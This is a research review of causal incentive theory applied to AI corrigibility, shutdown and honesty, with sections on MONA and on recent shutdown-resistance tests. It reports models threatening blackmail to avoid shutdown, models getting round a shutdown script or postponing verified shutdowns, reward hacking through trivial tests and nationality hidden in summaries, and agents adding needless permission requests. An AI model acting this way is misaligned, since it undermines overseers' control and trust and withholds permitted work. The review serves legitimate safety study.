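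*Discovering Agents* proves that its algorithm recovers the correct diagram from such experiments under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change. Another effectively requires agents to have separate goals. In the cooperative game behind the off-switch results, the human and the robot share a utility, so the algorithm wrongly identifies them as a single agent that makes all the decisions. This is a problem for corrigibility, which concerns how a machine treats a separate human.

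The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. If they record whether the agent stays on but leave out its reward, the algorithm will label staying on as what the agent maximises.

### Errors in earlier diagrams

The same paper found a fault in the group's own redesigned recommender, which maximises predicted clicks so that it has no incentive to control users' later opinions. Developers often build such prediction models from the past clicks of users whom recommendations had already influenced. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's choices. By the paper's test, the system is adapting to its own influence on people.

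The diagram also fits a system without this fault, whose predictions come from another source. *Discovering Agents* concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if the agents' decision rules are the only things that adapt to how other variables work. An ordinary causal influence diagram does not show whether this condition holds. An agent scored on an overseer's predicted approval could have the same fault if the predictions came from overseers whom earlier versions of the agent had flattered.

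The paper also discusses an example that Christiano raised privately in 2019, close to the one in the 2021 exchange. A critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent contains no instrumental control incentive on the world, although the whole system clearly steers the world. The algorithm instead finds two agents, an actor that maximises the critic's prediction and a critic that maximises its own accuracy.

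This corrects the diagram, but the analysis is incomplete because the group still had not defined incentives for systems with several agents. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does contain the expected incentive, so whether the incentive appears still depends on how much detail the designer includes.

### A test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar experiment to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if, were that outcome guaranteed, some other action would be just as good for it. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be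 destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect.

The agent in the earlier shutdown example earns 9 by disabling its button and 6 by leaving it alone. If the signal were guaranteed to stay off, leaving the button alone would earn 10. The agent therefore disables the button with the intention of keeping the signal off.

In the spare-parts variant, where disabling the button adds 0.5 instead of costing 1, the agent earns 10.5 by disabling it. Even if the signal is guaranteed to stay off, leaving the button alone earns only 10, so the agent still disables it. A tester who fixed only the signal would wrongly conclude that the agent did not intend to avoid shutdown. The full definition handles this by letting an agent intend several outcomes together. If the agent is guaranteed both the parts and that the signal stays off, it earns 10.5 without touching the button. But testers then have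 to try combinations of outcomes, and Ward and colleagues say that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes, which is hard to observe. A behavioural definition therefore has testers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. This definition provably agrees with the belief-based one if the agent acts optimally after every change to its environment and changes policy only for a strictly higher utility. A trained system can satisfy these conditions only approximately.

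Researchers first applied the test to published results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent ran past to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in many places changed its route when the coin moved. The two agents would look alike on the original levels. Similarly, an agent that stops on request during training might do so for a reason that no longer applies outside training.

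### Trying the test on a language model

A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, but the model can respond to new information in a prompt. Ward and colleagues argue that this makes it reasonable to apply their test to OpenAI's GPT-4. They changed a prompt so that an outcome was already certain, then checked whether the meaning of the model's answer changed.

In one example, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help. In another example, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, and kept trying when the user mentioned an apple.

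In a third example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this strange result means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the prompt named C-4. Alternatively, the name may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

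A test of shutdown would face the same difficulty, because telling a model that nobody can switch it off also draws attention to shutdown and might reveal that the model is being tested. The GPT-4 examples are single exchanges without success rates, so they show how to apply the definition but not how often a model has a given intention.

Researchers also need to know how consistently a model pursues any goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two measures from members of the group. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness by how well a supposed utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues measured it relative to the abilities a task requires. They found that a language model's goal-directedness is distinct from its performance and generalises across tasks.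 This distinction matters because a model that does not resist shutdown may lack either the ability or the persistence to do so.

### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it has low regret after a wide range of changes to that environment. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

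Their proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. As an invented example, suppose an agent bets on whether it will rain, winning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. We tell it that a machine will make it rain with probability *q*, and that otherwise the weather will take its natural course. If *p* is the natural chance of rain, an optimal agent switches its bet to rain when

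*q* + (1 − *q*)*p* = 0.5

If it switches at *q* = 0.375, *p* must be 0.2. With enough such experiments, researchers can recover the probabilities and arrows among all the variables that affect the agent's utility, except in rare, finely balanced environments. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and weak causal links may be missing from it. Richens and Everitt also recovered models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables.

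"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" argues that a sufficiently robust agent already contains a causal model, which developers could extract instead of drawing one by hand. The paper offers this result as an answer to people who doubt that causal definitions of incentives and intention are practical because causal models are hard to learn.

The theorem has two limitations when applied to shutdown. First, it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change anything else in the world that affects its utility. Betting on rain qualifies, but disabling a button to prevent a shutdown does not. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. Second, an agent's knowledge does not determine its goals. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility over the same variables, so an agent that understands how a request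 reaches its off switch could use that knowledge to obey reliably or to block the request.

### Agents that act over many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions change the world. The agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps. It must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

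√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent will probably pursue the easier one, so a series of such choices narrows down P. If P is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.05 when it can handle 201 steps.

Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the same agent with 201 steps can be wrong by just over 0.01, so it may not represent the event at all. Shutdown requests may be at least that rare in ordinary use, so a very capable agent could have learned almost nothing about what leads to one. Its developers could not infer from its good performance elsewhere how it would respond to a shutdown request.

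The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, which would include whatever determines an overseer's decision. The proof does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about P can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even an optimal one.

### What observed behaviour leaves open

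These theorems assume that the observer can change the agent's environment or goals many times, but developers often have records of an agent's behaviour in only one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what can be inferred from such records about the agent's decisions in other environments. It assumes that the agent maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

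The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a particular level. The table shows how often each treatment gives a good outcome under each of two models that the AI might have learned.

| Situation | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
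| Patients on the second drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, other model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the developers have observed, but an AI would choose the second treatment for the new patients under one model and the first under the other. The records limit the second treatment's advantage to between −40 and 80 percentage points, which does not rule out either choice.

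Bellot and colleagues derived an exact condition for when observers can rule out at least one decision by an AI in a new situation. The condition tends to hold if that situation was already common in the original environment. They also proved that observers cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an AI believes its decisions to be.

This weakens the evidence from ordinary shutdown tests. If an agent obeys every shutdown request but never has a realistic opportunity to disable its shutdown button, its record may fit both a model in which disabling the button would be useless and one in which it would benefit the agent. Testers can learn more by creating such opportunities under controlled conditions.

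### Training an AI to report what it knows

If behaviour leaves so much open, an overseer could ask the AI. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) used causal influence diagrams to study whether training can ensure an honest answer. Christiano and colleagues had posed the problem in 2021, asking how to train a capable AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

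Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the world and another for the AI's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely. For example, a football referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes is being honest but not truthful.

Developers can reward only what they can check, but rewarding correct answers may still encourage honesty, because the AI then does best by giving its best guess. The paper also proves that a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

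The problem arises when the developers' judgement becomes unreliable. In the paper's example, engineers train an AI to say whether code is correct. The AI could learn to give its own best guess or to predict what the engineers would say. If the engineers are always right during training, both policies earn the full reward. The policies differ later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineers to find. Friedl and colleagues call an AI that predicts the engineers' answers an evaluation simulator.

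If the engineers make training mistakes that the AI can predict, every AI that performs optimally in training will be an evaluation simulator. Occasional random mistakes need not cause this. If engineers mislabel one piece of code in ten at random, the correct label is still the one they are most likely to give. But if they approve a recognisable kind of faulty code six times in ten, the AI earns more reward by calling such code correct.

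The impossibility theorem applies when engineers make no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any AI that performs optimally in training over another. Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. The theorem itself relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. The proof constructs an evaluation simulator that performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method might produce any AI that does so. The proof does not show how likely this is. If a training method reliably favoured honest AIs, perhaps because honesty was easier to learn, the theorem would not apply to it. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing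 feedback on an AI's internal workings as another possible way out.

They also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the AI makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that every question is about the value of one variable. The result about predictable mistakes has the same restriction as the 2024 theorem on robust agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan partly lifted this restriction in 2025.

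### What this implies for an overseer

Friedl and colleagues' theorem has an implication for vigilance, the 2023 condition that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing is expected to be worse, though they do not discuss shutdown themselves. Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans. Ninety are safe, with a value of 1 each, and ten are dangerous, with a value of −100 each. The AI knows which plans are dangerous, but the overseer can identify only seven of them.

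With an honest AI, the overseer stops all ten dangerous plans and gains 90. An evaluation simulator only repeats what the overseer would have concluded anyway. If the overseer trusts it, three dangerous plans go ahead and the total is −210. An overseer who knew that the reports added nothing would do better to stop every plan and get 0. The overseer can therefore stay vigilant even when the AI is uninformative, but only by giving up the safe plans.

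Even an honest AI might not be enough, because in this formulation it only answers questions, and an overseer may not know which question to ask to uncover the danger.

The later work has mostly not returned to shutdown or correction. The group's website, Causal Incentives, lists papers up to 2024, and the most recent one on human control is Carey and Everitt's from 2023. *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the example of a robot that resists being switched off until it has fetched coffee, and classifies that resistance as intentional. Ward and colleagues did not test whether any trained system intends to avoid shutdown.

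## 2020 to 2026: Who has used the work, and why so few

Few researchers outside the Causal Incentives Working Group have used its work, and most of them have used only its terms. Some theorists have built on the definitions. A few projects have used the diagrams or the incentive concepts in a working system, but the two most substantial recent ones are not about shutdown.

### Borrowed terms and models

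In the 2024 thesis, Carey lists the work that followed. Other researchers proposed using instrumental control incentives to describe and measure manipulation, and one proposal would add incentive concepts to safety audits. Studies of unfair predictions and of deception built on the structural causal influence model, which adds functions and probabilities to the diagram. The deception study came from within the group.

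Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, adapted the same model for economics. They added limits on what an agent can choose, so that a consumer cannot spend more than they have. They also added a way to join small models into larger ones. For example, a household's savings connect a model of its spending in one period to a model of its spending in the next. Benthall belongs to the group, and the two mention its PyCID library but released their own software. They intend their work for simulating public policy and designing information systems, not for correcting AI.

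### A diagram in the prompt

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models use the diagrams. Before starting a task, the model draws a causal influence diagram of it by calling PyCID-based functions that add nodes and arrows. A checker looks for structural errors such as cycles and disconnected parts. The program then converts the diagram to text and adds it to the model's prompt, with instructions to find the node for the current stage of the task and think through the consequences of acting. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

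In one example, a coding agent decides whether to run a script. The diagram has one utility node for helpfulness and one for safety, and running a script that leaks user data would score badly on safety.

The method made agents refuse more harmful tasks. On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 4,050 cases of risky code, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with a diagram, 31% with the benchmark's own safety prompt and 18% with a basic prompt. The harmful code achieved its purpose in 42%, 54% and 70% of cases, respectively. On 35 high-risk tasks on a simulated phone, the diagram roughly tripled GPT-4o's refusal rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 86% of them. On a third benchmark, which includes many openly harmful requests, the gain over an existing safety prompt was smaller.

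Success rates on low-risk phone tasks also fell by up to 14% for GPT-4o and Claude, mainly because they asked permission to read text messages even when the user had told them to look something up there.

Hahm and colleagues used the group's notation and software but not its theorems. Their method applies no graphical criterion, and the checker cannot verify whether an arrow is true. The comparison with other prompts does not show whether the diagram itself helps or whether any long deliberation about consequences would work as well. Refusing a harmful task also differs from stopping on request, because careful weighing of consequences could lead a model to carry on if stopping halfway seemed more harmful.

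### MONA

Google DeepMind has made fuller use of the theory. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Sebastian Farquhar had also led the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, so the theory was being used by someone who had helped develop it.

The method addresses reward hacking that takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. It may therefore do something harmless-looking now that lets it collect undeserved reward later. A MONA agent maximises only

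immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing how the action turns out.

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from the action through every later state to rewards that the agent counts. The MONA diagram has no such paths, because the agent counts no rewards after the current step. Using the 2021 definition, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the ordinary agent has instrumental control incentives on all later states and rewards, and that the MONA agent has none. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading whoever gives the approval.

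The MONA paper tested its method in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. This model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA but did worse on good-quality held-out tests.

In the second, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without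 knowing the nationality.

The third was a board on which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, but the MONA agent did not block the camera.

One variation of the loan task shows why the missing paths matter. The researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the result a frozen copy of the model achieved when it continued from the agent's summary. This restored a path from the action through its consequences to the reward, and the model went back to hiding the nationality.

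Farquhar and colleagues did not test shutdown, but their theorem is relevant to it. Suppose disabling the shutdown button loses an agent 1 unit of reward today, running tomorrow is worth 10, and the overseer will request shutdown with probability 0.4. An ordinary agent disables the button because it gives up 1 for an expected gain of 4. A MONA agent counts only the loss today, so it leaves the button alone unless the overseer approves of disabling it. But if taking the button's parts would instead gain the agent 0.5 today, it takes them unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs that gain. As with path-specific objectives, the agent has no reason of its own to keep the button working.

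MONA can also make an agent less capable, because the agent will not learn strategies that work for reasons its overseer cannot see, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend training today's systems with MONA, because the risks from those systems are still limited. MONA cannot prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing code that simply returns the expected answers.

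Paul Christiano had proposed training agents on approval in 2014, and *MONA* explains the method in words before restating it as a theorem with a short proof, so it is hard to credit the diagrams with the invention. The diagram does make clear what the approval must not depend on.

### Other formal routes to corrigibility

Most recent formal work on corrigibility starts from something other than causal incentives. Thornley's 2024 paper on the shutdown problem examines what preferences an agent would need to have. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out the main theorem of Thornley's paper, which concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions,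 the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to get with one.

Thornley's remedy is an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths. In 2026 Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained small agents in gridworlds to approximate this. The reward encourages an agent to choose each available length equally often and to do as well as it can within the length it chooses. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before it shuts down, or press a button that delays the shutdown and then collect two. An ordinary agent always presses the button. The ideal agent under this reward presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. The trained agents came close to the ideal both in how evenly they chose between lengths and in how well they did within each.

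*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that even if the delay were worth 1,000 coins, the agent would still pass it up half the time. The paper calls this a high safety tax and questions whether the arguments for shutdown resistance are strong enough to justify it.

It cites no paper on causal incentives, although one of its main arguments is that a request to stop can warn an agent of danger and so give it a reason to comply. It credits this point to the off-switch game. The 2021 criterion for response incentives goes further by identifying diagrams in which a request can never be useful to the agent.

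*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* draws directly on the 2023 definition. Its agent has five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that gains on lower priorities cannot outweigh a loss on deference. For instance, with weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and a task worth between −1 and 1, an agent that acts without waiting for the human loses 14 on the first score and can gain at most 13 on truthfulness, low impact and the task together. If the agent learns the scores with small errors, the probability of a violation stays below a limit that grows in proportion to the errors.

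The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, meaning that a corrigible agent can do net harm and an agent that defies its overseers can do good overall. The paper therefore argues separately that its own agent benefits people. It shows that the agent is obedient, assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless on average, and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem.

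Yet the same paper criticises the causal work for assuming an explicit human utility baseline, which it says limits practical use. This criticism is fair for constrained optimisation, the algorithm that needs the human's true utility function, but less convincing for the definition, because both papers define vigilance by what is better for the human and neither explains how to guarantee it.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) instead gives the agent only one goal, the human's power to correct it. In one example, an agent told to draw cats volunteers that the drawings will use up art supplies and asks the human to tell it if there is a cheaper way. An overseer needs such information to stay vigilant, and an indifferent agent has no particular reason to offer it. But in another example, the agent keeps its thoughts about a bird outside the window to itself to avoid distracting the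 human, so what the human learns depends heavily on the agent's judgement of what matters.

*Corrigibility Transformation* adopts the three conditions of the 2023 definition, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses them as a standard of comparison. The discussion of corrigibility in *The Oversight Game* covers the 2015 paper, the off-switch game and the five-score agent, but not the causal definitions.

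### What current shutdown tests measure

Shutdown tests have meanwhile become common, and they rely on observing models' behavior. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 drew attention to an experiment in which the model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair.

Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instruction also explained how to comply. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*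 cites this as a reason to interpret the original result cautiously.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers inserted a shutdown request into recorded sessions of AI agents at work, then asked a model to continue. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two coding benchmarks and a set of real conversations between developers and AI. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator.

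Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developer conversations. The table gives results for the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks. The last column covers runs without signatures, where the researchers hid a fake request in a file or query result that the model had to read.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
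|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without signatures, the models that ignored the fewest real requests also tended to obey the most fake ones. Signatures helped most models a lot, but some still kept working after confirming that a request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had successfully verified the request.

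Biyani and colleagues' study comes close to a causal experiment, though they do not present it as one. They insert a request at an arbitrary point in a recording, which is much like the imposed request in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. That definition also requires obedience with probability 1, and no model in the study complied every time.

Their definition of a shutdown problem includes two decisions, but the models in this test make only the second. Everything before the shutdown request comes from a recording, often of a different agent, so a model has no chance to discourage the request or to build something that would outlast the shutdown. The test also doesn't examine whether a human would have known when to make the request.

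*ShutdownMod* cites theory from 2008 through Thornley's 2024 paper in its introduction, but none of it is about causal incentives. No AI company is known to have used the causal definitions in a system card or in its published principles for model behavior.

### Carey's explanation

Carey judged the attempt to use incentive concepts in safe AI design a partial success and asked why so few experiments had used them. Carey's first reason is that designers lack the causal knowledge. For example, to stop a recommender from manipulating its users, they need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or a good account of how users' tastes would change without it. Most leading AI systems do not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

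Richens and Everitt's theorem offers some hope, since it implies that a sufficiently robust agent has learned a causal model that designers might use. Carey doubts that this will solve the problem soon, because real systems cope with only some changes to their surroundings and so may not have the relevant causal knowledge. If they do have it, it may be spread over millions of weights. Carey suggests testing whether leading systems contain causal models, as researchers have done with programs that play chess and Othello, and working out how to extract them. Even then, the safer design might perform worse.

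Another reason is that the graphical criteria do not measure an incentive's strength. Obedience, vigilance and caution, for example, depend on exactly how one variable responds to another.

Data may not reveal the strength either, because the definitions compare two choices that an agent cannot both make on the same occasion. Suppose an agent can send its overseer one of two reports, and the overseer requests shutdown on half of all days whichever report arrives. The choice of report might make no difference. Or it might decide the overseer's response every day, if only the first report would prompt a request on half the days and only the second would on the other half.

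If one report is the baseline and the other earns the agent slightly more, there is an impact incentive on the request in the second case but not in the first. No experiment on the reports alone can distinguish the two cases, because nobody can send both reports to the same overseer on the same day. An agent's own causal model may not help either. Carey notes that the theorem on robust agents guarantees a model that predicts the effects of interventions, which is not enough to answer questions of this kind.

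Carey therefore advises researchers to start from a safety problem rather than from the concepts, and gives the example of getting an AI system to explain its decisions. Response incentives give a first answer, because they identify which observations would change an optimal decision. A full answer would also require measuring how much each observation matters and finding out whether the system can explain itself at all, which has little to do with incentives. The 2023 work on shutdown had already taken this approach, and other corrigibility researchers have used that work more directly than any other part of the programme.

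### Doctorates, changing interests and language models

Missing causal knowledge explains the slow uptake of path-specific objectives better than it explains the slow uptake of the other work. A designer needs to know only the training objective to see that a MONA agent does not count later rewards. People who want to know whether a model obeys a shutdown request can send it one, which is easier than modelling its incentives.

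Of the 13 members listed in the 2023 tutorial by Carey and colleagues, 11 were at universities and two were at Google DeepMind. Carey said in 2021 that projects had to fit within people's doctorates, and a proof about a class of diagrams is easier to fit into a thesis than an experiment on a company's large model. This probably also slowed practical work, but it cannot explain the lack of interest elsewhere.

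By 2024 the Causal Incentives Working Group had shifted its attention, and its website leads with papers on world models and intention. Its series of posts for a wider audience, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, also stopped early. The series was meant to cover agency, incentives, misspecification, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility, but the group published only five posts: an introduction and one each on causality, agency, incentives and reward hacking. It never published the post on corrigibility, or separate posts on generalisation and fairness.

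In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, the last post in the series to appear, Ward, Everitt and colleagues announced that the next would be about systems that learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. A reader pointed out that there was no next post and was told it had "got stuck on the backburner".

Corrigibility is also a small field, so any theory of it would have had few potential users. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts six research agendas that address the difficulty of making an agent accept shutdown or modification, compared with 26 for the risk that a superintelligence fools its human supervisors and 29 for goals that fail to carry over to new situations.

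The most serious explanation is that the diagrams suit language models poorly. Developers train these models partly on human feedback, so a path always leads from the model's behaviour through the human to the reward. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* finds an incentive to manipulate the human on this path, even when a second AI system helps the human to judge or the human can inspect the model's internals. These measures may differ greatly in how much manipulation they prevent, but the criterion gives the same result for all of them, much as Christiano had feared in 2021.

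The reward is also only one influence on what a language model does. In the MONA loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed a sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided stating it and hid it in the tone of the summary, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing an incentive from training does not guarantee good behaviour if a model has picked up other motives.

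The software around a model can matter as much as its training. In the *ShutdownMod* tests on command-line tasks, Fable 5 always complied when it could check signatures, but failed to comply 23% of the time when it could not. The trained model was the same in both cases, so a diagram of its training objective would have been the same too.
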